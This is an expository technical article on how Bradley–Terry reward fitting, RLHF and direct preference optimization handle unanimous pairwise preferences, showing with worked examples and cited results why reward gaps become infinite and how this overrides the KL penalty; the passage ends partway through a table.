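# Unbounded reward gaps from unanimous pairwise preferences

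## How pairwise comparisons become rewards and policies

Developers of AI language models often train them on pairwise comparisons. A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the developer collects many thousands of these picks. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, uses the picks to assign each response a reward. The difference between two rewards determines the predicted probability that a rater prefers one response to the other. Training then makes the language model more likely to produce high-reward responses.

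Suppose a hundred raters compare two versions of an answer that differ by a single comma, and all of them pick the version with the comma, though each likes it only slightly better. The reward difference that best fits their choices is infinite. It would also be infinite if all hundred had picked a correct diagnosis over a dangerous one, because the records show only which answer each rater chose, not how strongly they preferred it.

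In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training, Lambert describes interfaces where raters mark how strongly they prefer a response on a five-point or eight-point scale. Developers usually reduce each mark to a winner and a loser before fitting starts, so a slight preference is recorded the same way as a strong one. A table of data formats in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a pairwise comparison is simple but "may hide intensity of preference". The record also shows only which response the rater found better, and both may be wrong.

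Many comparisons now involve no human rater. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the developers of OLMo 3, an open language model, built 125,000 pairs for part of its training data by taking the winning response from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the losing response from a far smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B. Each pair has one record and a winner that the developers chose in advance. A pair is unanimous if every recorded comparison of it has the same winner, so a pair with a single record is always unanimous.

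### The Bradley–Terry model

Write y and y′ for two responses to the same prompt, and r(y) for the reward of y. The Bradley–Terry model is the assumption that

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a probability. It maps 0 to one half, large positive numbers to values near 1, and large negative numbers to values near 0. The predictions depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change them. This makes the reward gap Δ = r(y) − r(y′) convenient to work with.

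The logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds, converts a probability p back to a gap: Δ = log(p/(1 − p)). A response that wins three times out of four has odds of 3 to 1, so the gap is log 3, or about 1.10.

| Probability that y beats y′ | Odds | Reward gap Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |
| 0.999 | 999 to 1 | 6.91 |

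The Elo rating system in chess uses the same formula with a different unit, so a reward gap of 1 is about 174 Elo points. On either scale, the gap grows faster as the probability approaches 1. Raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 2.20 units of reward to the gap, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 2.40, although the second increase is only nine percentage points. Each additional nine in the probability, such as going from 0.99 to 0.999, adds about 2.3. The column could continue indefinitely without reaching a probability of exactly 1, which requires an infinite gap, as Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*.

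Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define the preference probability as the chance that a rater drawn at random prefers y, so 0.9 means that one rater in ten disagrees. The probability could also describe a single rater whose choices vary. In both cases, the reward gap measures how consistent the choices are, in units of the noise in them.

### Fitting the rewards

Nobody observes the probabilities directly, so the developer has to estimate the rewards from wins and losses. Pick some trial rewards. The Bradley–Terry model then gives every recorded outcome a probability, and the product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the data. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the set of rewards that makes the product as large as possible. Multiplying thousands of small numbers is awkward, so in practice developers take the logarithm, flip the sign and minimize the average over all comparisons of

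loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

This is the logistic loss. It equals 0.69 when the gap is 0, 0.11 when the winner leads by 2.20, and 2.30 when the winner trails by 2.20. Compared with a gap of 0, a confident mistake therefore raises the loss much more than a confident success lowers it. Now suppose 75 of the hundred raters choose the comma and 25 reject it. A wider gap lowers the loss on the 75 records and raises it on the 25. The total loss is lowest at Δ = 1.10, where the model's probability equals the observed share of 0.75.

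Christiano and colleagues applied this method to training AI agents in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). People watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the clip they preferred from each pair. The researchers then fitted a reward function to these choices, adding up the reward over each clip. For language models, a whole response takes the place of the clip.

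### From rewards to a policy by reinforcement learning

A policy is the set of probabilities with which a model produces each possible response to a prompt; π(y) is the probability of response y. The older route from comparisons to a policy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer begins by fine-tuning a pretrained model on good example responses, and the result serves as the reference policy, π_ref. Next comes the reward model, which the developer trains on the comparisons with the logistic loss. It is usually a language model with one extra layer, Lambert explains, so that it outputs a single number instead of text. The last stage adjusts the policy to maximize

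(expected reward under π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses that the trained policy produces, and it is zero when the two policies are the same. The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from π_ref. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for this penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and a policy trained to maximize reward alone can collapse into repeating one high-scoring answer.

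The best policy for this objective has a closed form:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all possible responses, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This means π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). In *Lecture 6* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert describes this as a reweighting that multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales the results.

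The proof starts by putting the reward and the penalty under one average, which makes the objective −β times the average of log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β))]. Dividing the denominator by Z makes it a probability distribution and adds a term β log Z. The objective is then β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and the distribution in the formula. The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are the same, so the best π is the one in the formula.

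A developer cannot compute this policy directly, because Z is a sum over every text the model could write. Reinforcement learning approximates this policy by trial and error. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the policy towards responses that score higher. This takes a lot of computing resources. Wolfe, in *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, counts four models that PPO has to hold in memory: the policy, the reference, the reward model and a value function that predicts future reward.

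### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), runs the closed-form solution backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Every policy is therefore the best policy for some reward, and the first term on the right is its implicit reward. The intractable Z is still there. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and both responses answer the same prompt and share the same Z, so it cancels:

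Δ = r(winner) − r(loser) = βh, where

h = log(π(winner)/π_ref(winner)) − log(π(loser)/π_ref(loser)).

The quantity h is the log-ratio gap. It measures how far training has raised the log-odds of the winner over the loser, compared with the reference policy. Substituting βh for the reward gap in the logistic loss yields the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(βh).

Computing it for a pair takes four numbers, the log-probabilities of both responses under the policy and under the frozen reference. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference, so h is 0 and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Each gradient step then raises the winner's log-probability relative to the loser's, with a strength of β · σ(−βh). This strength starts at β/2, rises towards β for a pair that the policy ranks in the wrong order, and shrinks as h grows. The loss depends only on h, not on the winner's own probability, and Lambert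 notes that training can lower both probabilities, with the loser's falling faster.

DPO still involves reward modelling, though some practitioners think otherwise because it needs no separate reward model. Wolfe explains that DPO trains a reward model with the usual loss, except that the reward model is the policy itself. DPO therefore relies on the Bradley–Terry model's assumptions about reward gaps. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy when the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences perfectly.

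DPO spread quickly because it is simple and takes little compute. Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models whose developers used it or a variant. In the lecture, Lambert calls it a path to a solid model but not to the best one, and thinks most large laboratories have the engineers to get more out of other methods. DPO was still in use in November 2026, when the technical report *Limite 1B* described a DPO run of 140 updates, each on 128 preference pairs.

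### What β does to a finite gap

The closed-form solution sets the best log-ratio gap at h = Δ/β, where Δ is the reward gap, so raising β should keep the trained policy nearer the reference. If a prompt has only two possible responses, the reference policy gives each half the probability, and raters prefer one of them 99% of the time, then the reward gap is 4.6 and the best log-ratio gap is 4.6/β.

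| β | Best log-ratio gap h | Probability left to the loser |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | about 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 1 | 4.6 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.46 | 39% |
| 100 | 0.046 | 49% |

At β = 1 the policy matches the raters' split of 99 to 1. At β = 10 the loser keeps about 39% of the probability. Compared with the reference, this policy gains 0.52 in expected reward and incurs a penalty of 0.26. Dropping the loser altogether would gain 2.30 but incur a penalty of 10 × log 2, or 6.93, so the net result would be worse than not training.

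Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, write the same relation in odds, without assuming that the reference gives both responses equal probability. They show that the trained policy's odds equal the reference odds times (p/(1 − p))^(1/β), where p is the raters' probability of preferring the winner. A reference that heavily favours the loser can therefore outweigh a strong preference. If the reference gives the loser 99.9%, a reward gap of 4.6 at β = 1 raises the winner's probability only to about 9%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, use such cases to argue that the derivation of DPO tacitly assumes that the best RLHF policy favours the preferred response, and that the two methods diverge when it does not. The algebra does not need this assumption, since Δ = βh holds whichever response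 the best policy favours. Their cases do show that the penalized objective itself can leave a clearly preferred response less likely than the alternative if the reference favours the alternative strongly enough.

In practice, developers often set β low. Chen and colleagues used 0.1 for a summarization task and 0.7 for one of their translation tasks. At 0.1, a preference of only 75% turns even odds under the reference model into odds of 3¹⁰, about 59,000 to 1. *Limite 1B* used β = 5 but divided each log-ratio by the length of the response. For two responses of 100 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), this is only as strict as a β of 0.05 in the ordinary loss.

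But a developer who wanted a more cautious policy could make other choices. In the two-response example, a β of about 2.1 would leave the loser a tenth of the probability. For any finite gap, the developer can choose a β that gives the loser any share below half.

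## Why a response that always wins gets an infinite reward gap

That choice of β assumes a finite reward gap, but the maximum-likelihood estimate of the gap is often infinite. This can happen even with a single pair of responses.

Suppose raters compare y with y′, and y wins w times and loses l times. At a reward gap of Δ, the total logistic loss is

w · log(1 + e^(−Δ)) + l · log(1 + e^Δ).

The slope of the total is l · σ(Δ) − w · σ(−Δ), which is zero when σ(Δ) = w/(w + l). Converting this probability to a gap gives

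Δ = log(w/l).

When l is 0, the second term disappears and the slope becomes −w · σ(−Δ), which is negative at every finite Δ. Widening the gap therefore always lowers the loss. With a hundred wins, the loss is 69.3 at a gap of 0, 1.0 at a gap of 4.6 and 0.01 at a gap of 9.2. It approaches zero but never reaches it, so it has no minimum. Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, say that the maximum-likelihood estimate (MLE) does not exist in such a case. Calling the gap infinite is shorthand for this.

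The calculation uses only w and l, so the comma and the diagnosis have the same loss curve. A hundred wins give a hundred times the loss of one win at any given gap, but both curves keep falling as the gap grows. If the true gap were 1.10, the response would win a single comparison with probability 0.75, but it would win a hundred in a row with probability of only about 3 × 10⁻¹³. A hundred wins therefore rule out small gaps that one win allows, but the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite in both cases.

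The estimate is also very sensitive to the last dissenting rater. A split of 98 to 2 gives a gap of 3.89, 99 to 1 gives 4.60, and 100 to 0 gives infinity. Replacing the logistic function with another curve doesn't help if that curve also approaches 1 without reaching it. Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, notes that the estimate fails under the same condition in Thurstone's model, an older comparison model that uses the normal distribution.

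### Deterministic preferences and small samples

An infinite estimate is correct when the preference is deterministic, because the true choice probability is then 1 and the true reward gap is infinite. More comparisons would not change the estimate. The OLMo 3 pairs are an example, because the larger model's response wins by design.

In other cases, raters would sometimes disagree, but the developer has too few labels to see it. Suppose the true probability of preferring y is 0.8, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39. Three labels all agree with probability 0.8³ + 0.2³, or 52%, and five labels all agree 33% of the time. The table gives the chance of a unanimous pair for other probabilities.

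| True probability | True gap | 1 label | 3 labels | 5 labels | 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 100% | 28% | 9% | 0.6% |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 100% | 52% | 33% | 11% |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 100% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 100% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

If the true preference is 0.6, a few more labels will usually include a dissenting one and make the estimated reward gap finite, but if it is 0.99, even a hundred labels are unanimous 37% of the time. We can't tell from unanimous labels alone whether the preference is deterministic or the sample is too small. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the gap is infinite in both cases.

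Small samples are normal in preference training. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) contrasts reward modelling, where comparisons are extremely sparse, with the public arenas that rank AI models against each other, which the Bradley–Terry model fits well. An arena estimates one score for each AI model and can collect many votes on each, but a reward model has to score individual responses, and raters may see most of those only once.

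*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how a single comparison can spoil otherwise accurate reward estimates. In its example, three options have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset has 1,000 comparisons of option 1 with option 2, but only one of option 1 with option 3. Option 1 has a 0.73 chance of winning each comparison. Over 1,000 comparisons, its share of wins will be close to 0.73, and the estimated gap between options 1 and 2 will usually be within 0.14 of the true value.

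The single comparison between options 1 and 3 gives an infinite gap whichever option wins. Option 1 wins with probability 0.73 and gets an infinitely higher fitted reward than option 3, but with probability 0.27 option 3 wins and gets the infinitely higher reward, even though it is the worse option. A policy that maximized the fitted reward would then always choose option 3, whose true reward is 0, despite a thousand records that show how good option 1 is compared with option 2.

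Zhu and colleagues generalize the example in their Theorem 2.2. For any number of comparisons n above 500, there is a three-option problem where, with probability at least 0.09, the expected loss of the fitted rewards on new comparisons exceeds that of the true rewards by more than any constant C. In the proof, each of the n comparisons involves options 1 and 3 with probability 1/n, and options 1 and 2 otherwise. The chance that options 1 and 3 meet exactly once is at least 0.36. Option 3 then wins with probability at least 0.26, so both happen with probability at least 0.09. In that event, the fitted model gives zero probability to option 1 beating option 3. Option 1 actually wins 73% of comparisons between the two, and the logistic loss on each such win is infinite.

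The probability of an arbitrarily large loss is at least 0.36, so the bound of 0.09 is lower than it needs to be. An infinite gap in the right direction also has an infinite expected loss, because option 3 would still win 27% of new comparisons. The 0.09 bound does apply to choosing the wrong option. Zhu and colleagues show in a corollary that a policy that takes the option with the highest fitted reward loses a full unit of true reward with at least that probability. They add that with more than three options, the probability of an arbitrarily large loss can come close to 1.

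This is consistent with the standard theorem that maximum-likelihood estimates converge to the true rewards as data accumulate. The theorem assumes that every pair keeps a fixed share of the comparisons, so each pair's count grows without limit. In Zhu and colleagues' construction, the rare pair's share shrinks as the dataset grows, so its expected count stays at one. Similarly, if a developer expands a preference dataset by adding new prompts and responses, the number of comparisons grows, but each pair still has only one.

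### Chains of wins

When raters compare more than two responses to the same prompt, a unanimous pair can still have a finite gap, because comparisons with other responses also affect the estimates. Lester Ford published the exact condition for finite estimates in 1957. It uses a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of every recorded comparison. A finite estimate exists, and is unique up to adding a constant to every reward, if and only if the arrows lead from every response to every other response, possibly through others in between. Mathematicians call such a graph strongly connected. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) states the theorem in this form. Bong and Rinaldo also credit the condition to Ernst Zermelo, who introduced the model in 1929, before Bradley and Terry.

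Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, give Ford's condition in another form: the responses cannot be split into two groups so that one group won every comparison between them. This form makes half of the proof easy. Suppose group A won every comparison with group B, and add the same positive constant to every reward in A. The gaps within each group stay the same, but every gap between the groups widens in A's favour. The loss keeps falling as the constant grows, so it has no minimum. If nobody compared the two groups, adding the constant doesn't change the loss, so the gap between them could be anything.

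For the other half, suppose a's reward exceeds b's by D, and a chain of m wins leads from b to a. The rewards rise by D along this chain, so in at least one comparison the loser's reward exceeds the winner's by D/m or more. That comparison alone adds more than D/m to the loss. The loss therefore grows without limit as D grows, so its minimum must be at a finite gap.

In a dataset where a beats b, b beats c, and a beats c, no chain of wins leads back to a, and all three gaps are infinite. If c beats a instead, each pair is still unanimous, but a chain of wins now leads from every response to every other. The three gaps must add up to zero around this cycle, so widening one in the winner's favour lowers the sum of the other two. The loss is lowest when all three gaps are zero, even if a hundred raters make each comparison and all agree.

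A unanimous pair therefore forces an infinite gap only when no chain of wins leads from the loser back to the winner. Even a chain of single wins can keep the gap finite. Suppose a beats b in all 100 of their comparisons, b beats c once, and c beats a once. The gap between a and b, which would be infinite without c, is then 4.69, close to the 4.60 that a 99-to-1 split would give.

A finite gap can still be inaccurate. In the cycle, the fitted model predicts a 50% chance for each response in every pair, although the raters were unanimous about all of them. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that no set of scores can reproduce such preferences. The three pairs have three separate probabilities, but the model has only two free parameters to fit them because its predictions depend only on differences in reward.

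Butler and Whelan work out what the estimate implies for any two responses:

- If chains of wins run in both directions, the fitted probability lies strictly between 0 and 1.
- If a chain runs in one direction only, the fitted probability is 1, even if nobody compared the two responses directly.
- If no chain runs either way, the fitted probability could be anything. This happens to a and b when the only records are that each of them beat c.

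Sports leagues run into the same problem. Yan fitted the 2008 season of the National Football League, in which each of the 32 teams played only 13 of the others. The Detroit Lions won no games, which was enough to make the estimate fail. Yan added a small fraction of a win to both sides for every pair of teams that had played, which is one of several ways to make the estimates finite. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022) suggest in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* that analysing two groups separately is more reasonable when one has never won against the other. A football league could then still rank 31 teams, but if a prompt has only two responses, each group would contain a single response and there would be no gap to estimate.

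Han and colleagues study how many comparisons are needed to satisfy Ford's condition when pairs are picked at random from n items whose true rewards lie within a bounded range. For large n, a finite estimate exists with near certainty if the expected number of opponents per item grows faster than (log n)². A preference dataset with two responses per prompt falls far short of this because each response has one opponent and raters do not compare responses across prompts. The only possible chain from the loser back to the winner is therefore a direct win, which does not exist if there is only one record per pair.

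Collecting more responses per prompt does not necessarily prevent infinite reward gaps either. Sometimes a rater ranks several responses from best to worst, and the developer splits the ranking into all its pairs. If each prompt has only one ranking, a lower-ranked response never beats a higher-ranked one in these pairs.

### Separation in logistic regression

Fitting the Bradley–Terry model is a special case of logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. Logistic regression gives infinite weights on some datasets. Albert and Anderson, and Santner and Duffy, classified these datasets in the 1980s, and Butler and Whelan apply that classification to paired comparisons.

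A dataset has complete separation if some set of rewards puts the winner strictly above the loser in every record. Scaling up those rewards then brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. A dataset has quasi-complete separation if complete separation is impossible, but some set of rewards puts the winner above the loser in some records and ties them in the rest. Some of the gaps are then infinite, and the rest may be finite. Otherwise the data overlap and all gaps are finite, which is Ford's condition again.

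| Records | Type | Gap of a over b | Gap of b over c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a beats b, b beats c, a beats c | Complete separation | infinite | infinite |
| a beats b in 75 of 100 comparisons, and both always beat c | Quasi-complete separation | 1.10 | infinite |
| a beats b, b beats c, c beats a | Overlap | 0 | 0 |
| a beats b 100 times, b beats c once, c beats a once | Overlap | 4.69 | −2.34 |

So far, each response has had its own reward, which the developer could adjust without affecting the others. A reward model computes all its rewards from the text with one shared set of weights, and this can keep the gaps finite. For example, the reward could be proportional to the length of the response. If raters chose the longer response for some prompts and the shorter one for others, no weight on length would rank every pair correctly, and the best weight would be finite even with one record per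 pair.

A large language model is far more flexible than this. Given enough training, it can often rank nearly all of its training pairs correctly. If it ranks all of them correctly, doubling the weights of its last layer doubles every reward gap and lowers the loss on every record. The gaps can then grow without limit again, even though the model shares its weights across all responses.

### How fast the gap grows in training

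No training run lasts for ever, so the fitted gap is always finite in practice. Its size can be worked out exactly for one unanimous pair if the gap itself is the only number in training. Gradient descent starts from Δ = 0 and moves the gap at a speed equal to the downward slope of the loss, which for one record is

dΔ/dt = σ(−Δ) = 1/(1 + e^Δ).

Here t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, for small steps. Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^Δ and integrating gives

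Δ + e^Δ = t + 1.

For large t, the exponential accounts for almost all of the left-hand side, and Δ is close to log t.

| t | Gap Δ | Fitted probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.999999 | 0.000001 |

Each tenfold increase in training adds about 2.3 to the gap, which adds another nine to the probability (from 0.99 to 0.999, for example). The final gap depends on the length of the run and the size of its steps, so two runs on the same records can produce gaps that differ by a factor of two or three.

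When the developer averages the loss over a large dataset, a single record has little weight, so its gap grows more slowly. In the three-option example, the gap from the lone comparison would reach only about 7 after a million steps of size 1. But a gap of 7 means odds of more than a thousand to one, and in 27% of datasets those odds would favour the worse option.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves a general version of this result for models that compute a weighted sum of features. If some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly, no finite weights minimize the loss. Over t steps of gradient descent, the weights grow without bound in proportion to log t, while the training loss falls roughly as 1/t. The weights grow in the maximum-margin direction, which makes the smallest margin on any training example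 as large as possible for weights of a given overall size.

The ratios between diverging reward gaps therefore converge, but to values that don't depend on strength of preference. For the strict ranking of a over b over c, with a separate reward for each response, the maximum-margin rewards are 1, 0 and −1, so the gap between a and c approaches twice the gap between a and b. If a and b differed by a comma and c were dangerous, the fitted rewards would still approach equal spacing. Using a hundred raters instead of one would only add a constant to the gaps, about 4.6 if the developer sums the loss over records, so the ratios would still approach the same values.

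Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, cover datasets that are only partly separable. They show that any dataset divides uniquely into a separable part and a remainder. The weights grow as log t along the separable part and converge to a finite optimum for the remainder. This matches the quasi-complete case in the table above, where training would bring the gap between a and b to 1.10 while c kept falling behind. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extends the result to constant step sizes, including large ones.

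These rates are for plain gradient descent. Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimizer that divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. A shrinking gradient slows Adam less, so the gap can grow faster than log t. In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, Adam ranked all the training data correctly but did not converge to the maximum-margin direction.

A growing gap eventually makes predictions worse, even when it has the right sign. Suppose again that the true probability is 0.8 and the one recorded comparison went to the better response. The expected loss on a new comparison reaches its minimum of 0.50 at t ≈ 4.4, when the fitted gap equals the true gap of 1.39. At a gap of 4.6, the expected loss is 0.93. Beyond t ≈ 29, the fitted gap gives a higher expected loss than assigning each response a probability of 0.5.

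Soudry and colleagues observed a similar effect in an image classifier. Between 50 and 4,000 passes through the training data, its training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and its loss on held-out images rose from 0.52 to 1.18. Its error rate on the held-out images still fell, from 12.4% to 8.9%. The classifier's scores became more overconfident even as it picked the right label more often. If a reward model behaves the same way, its ranking of responses can improve while the sizes of its reward gaps become less accurate.

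Zhu and colleagues tested this on reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters. A larger reward model labeled each pair by choosing the winner at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, so the true gaps were finite. With the ordinary logistic loss, the small models began to overfit after one or two passes through the data. On a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, their accuracy on held-out pairs also fell. Exaggerated gaps alone would not explain this drop, which means the models had become worse at ranking responses. On a second dataset, of summaries, accuracy did not drop significantly.

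## How the infinite gap defeats the KL penalty

One purpose of the KL penalty is to limit the damage from such errors. A policy that stays near the reference cannot follow an exaggerated reward very far. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed that this protection fails when the reward gap is infinite.

When every rater prefers y to y′, the reward gap Δ is infinite. The closed-form solution sets the odds of the loser against the winner at

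π(y′)/π(y) = (π_ref(y′)/π_ref(y)) · e^(−Δ/β).

An infinite reward gap Δ divided by any β is still infinite, so exp(−Δ/β) is zero and the losing response gets no probability, whether β is 0.1 or 1,000.

Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and β is 100. Dropping the losing response altogether incurs a KL penalty of β log 2, or 69.3, however large the reward gap Δ is. Leaving it a share q of the probability lowers expected reward by qΔ. At a gap of 4.6, keeping its full half lowers expected reward by only 2.3, so the best policy stays close to the reference. But for any fixed q above zero, qΔ eventually exceeds 69.3 as Δ grows, and dropping the response is then better than leaving it that share.

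The KL penalty's effect weakens only gradually as a preference approaches certainty. The table gives the β that would leave the loser with a tenth of the probability, again with equal reference probabilities.

| Probability that raters prefer the winner | β that leaves the loser 10% |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.99 | 2.1 |
| 0.999 | 3.1 |
| 0.999999 | 6.3 |
| 1 | none |

Even if only one rater in a million disagreed, a β of 6.3 would be enough. A developer who knew the true probabilities could therefore handle nearly deterministic preferences. But a few unanimous labels give an estimated probability of exactly 1, which is the case in the last row.

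*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives a theorem that, without a KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward. When the reward gap between two responses is infinite, the penalized objective has the same solution at every β.

### The value of a preference probability

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to how much RLHF and DPO value each preference probability. They write a general objective in which the policy π maximizes

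(average of Ψ(P(y beats y′))) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The average runs over responses y from the policy and opponents y′ from μ, the distribution that supplied the responses for comparison. Ψ can be any non-decreasing function, and it sets how much each preference probability is worth.

Suppose Ψ is the logit and the Bradley–Terry model holds. Then Ψ(P(y beats y′)) equals r(y) − r(y′), and averaging over opponents leaves r(y) minus a constant. This is the RLHF objective, so RLHF, DPO and the logit version of the general objective all have the same best policy. RLHF and DPO therefore maximize the average log-odds that raters prefer the model's response, rather than the average share of raters who prefer it.

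Raising a preference probability from 0.5 to 0.75 adds 1.10 logits, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.31. Among 1,000 raters, the first increase requires winning over 250 people and the second requires nine, so each of the nine adds about 58 times as much, on average, as each of the 250. Winning over the one remaining rater would add an infinite amount.

The equivalence holds only if the Bradley–Terry model does. In the unanimous cycle where a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each response has a logit of plus infinity against one opponent and minus infinity against the other, so the logit objective is undefined. DPO fits reward gaps of zero to the same records and leaves the policy at the reference policy.

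Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues recommend a bounded Ψ, which limits what any preference can be worth and lets a large enough β outweigh it.

### Policies that minimize the DPO loss

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, extend the argument from one pair to a whole dataset. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. The DPO loss is then a sum of independent terms, one for each pair, of the form −log σ(βh), where h is the pair's log-ratio gap. Each term approaches zero only as h goes to infinity, so minimizing the loss sends h to infinity for every pair, at every β above zero (Proposition 1).

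Under their Corollary 1, if the reference gives every response some probability, a policy minimizes the loss exactly when it gives every loser zero probability and every winner more than zero, however small. For example, in a dataset with two pairs, one policy could give each winner 50%. Another could give each winner one in a billion and put the rest on a string of random characters that appears nowhere in the data. Both policies have a loss of zero because they give the losers zero probability.

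The infinite gap accounts for the losers' zero probabilities, but the policy can neglect the winners because the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of probabilities within each pair. This would be true even if raters disagreed. With a 75-to-25 split, β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, the loss is lowest when the winner is three times as likely as the loser. Probabilities of three in a billion and one in a billion give the same loss as 75% and 25%. The data place no limit on the random string's reward because nobody compared it with anything.

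The corollary also doesn't determine which of these policies training would reach. Suppose each response has its own score and the policy is a softmax over these scores. A gradient step on a pair raises the winner's score, lowers the loser's by the same amount and leaves all other scores unchanged. The winners then end up with nearly all the probability, and the random string gets almost none. Gradient descent can reach the bad policies only if the responses share parameters, as they do in a language model.

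Fisch and colleagues show how sharing can do this with a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. Each word has one score, and a response's probability is proportional to the exponential of the sum of its words' scores. The two responses have the same length, and all scores start at zero. Each gradient step changes a word's score in proportion to the difference between its counts in the winner and the loser, so words that appear equally often in both stay at zero.

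For example, take a vocabulary of 1,000 words, with "the test is safe" as the winner and "the test is risky" as the loser. Training raises the score of "safe" by an amount s, lowers the score of "risky" by s and leaves the other 998 scores at zero. The table uses β = 0.1.

| s | Log-ratio gap h | DPO loss | Probability of the winner | Probability of "safe safe safe safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 1 in 10¹² | 1 in 10¹² |
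| 5.8 | 11.6 | 0.27 | about 1 in 10¹⁰ | 0.4% |
| 10 | 20 | 0.13 | about 1 in 10¹³ | 84% |
| 15 | 30 | 0.05 | about 3 in 10²⁰ | 99.9% |

The loss falls with each row of the table. The winner's probability first rises about a hundredfold, then drops far below its starting value, because "safe" crowds out the three words that the winner also needs. Fisch and colleagues prove that an upper bound on the winner's probability never rises during training, which is compatible with this early rise in the probability itself.

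They also prove that the winner's log-probability keeps falling relative to that of a string that repeats the word with the largest surplus. In the example, the winner falls behind "safe safe safe safe" by 3s. If two 100-word answers differed in a single word, the winner would fall behind by 99s. If the answers had no words in common and the winner used each word once, it wouldn't fall behind at all. The winner falls furthest behind when the two responses are nearly identical, like the two that differ by a comma.

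A real language model predicts each word from the words before it, so it can make "safe" more likely after "the test is" without making it equally likely everywhere else. The bag-of-words case proves that DPO can drive down the probability of a preferred response through shared parameters, but it isn't evidence of how often this happens in practice.

### What β changes

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, describes "two roles" of β: it weights the KL penalty in the RLHF objective and multiplies the log-ratio gap h in the DPO loss. When raters disagree, the dissenting records pull h back, and a larger β moves the balance point closer to the reference. A unanimous pair has no dissenting records, so nothing in the loss pulls h back. Fisch and colleagues conclude that β can limit how fast training reaches the degenerate solution but "cannot alter the final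 destination".

β affects the speed in two ways. It multiplies the gradient in most versions of DPO, as *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) points out, so a small β makes the first steps smaller. It also multiplies h inside the logistic function, so a large β makes the gradient fade at a smaller h. If h is the only number in training, the earlier formula for the growth of a reward gap applies to βh, with β²t in place of t. As before, t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

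| t | h at β = 0.1 | h at β = 1 | h at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
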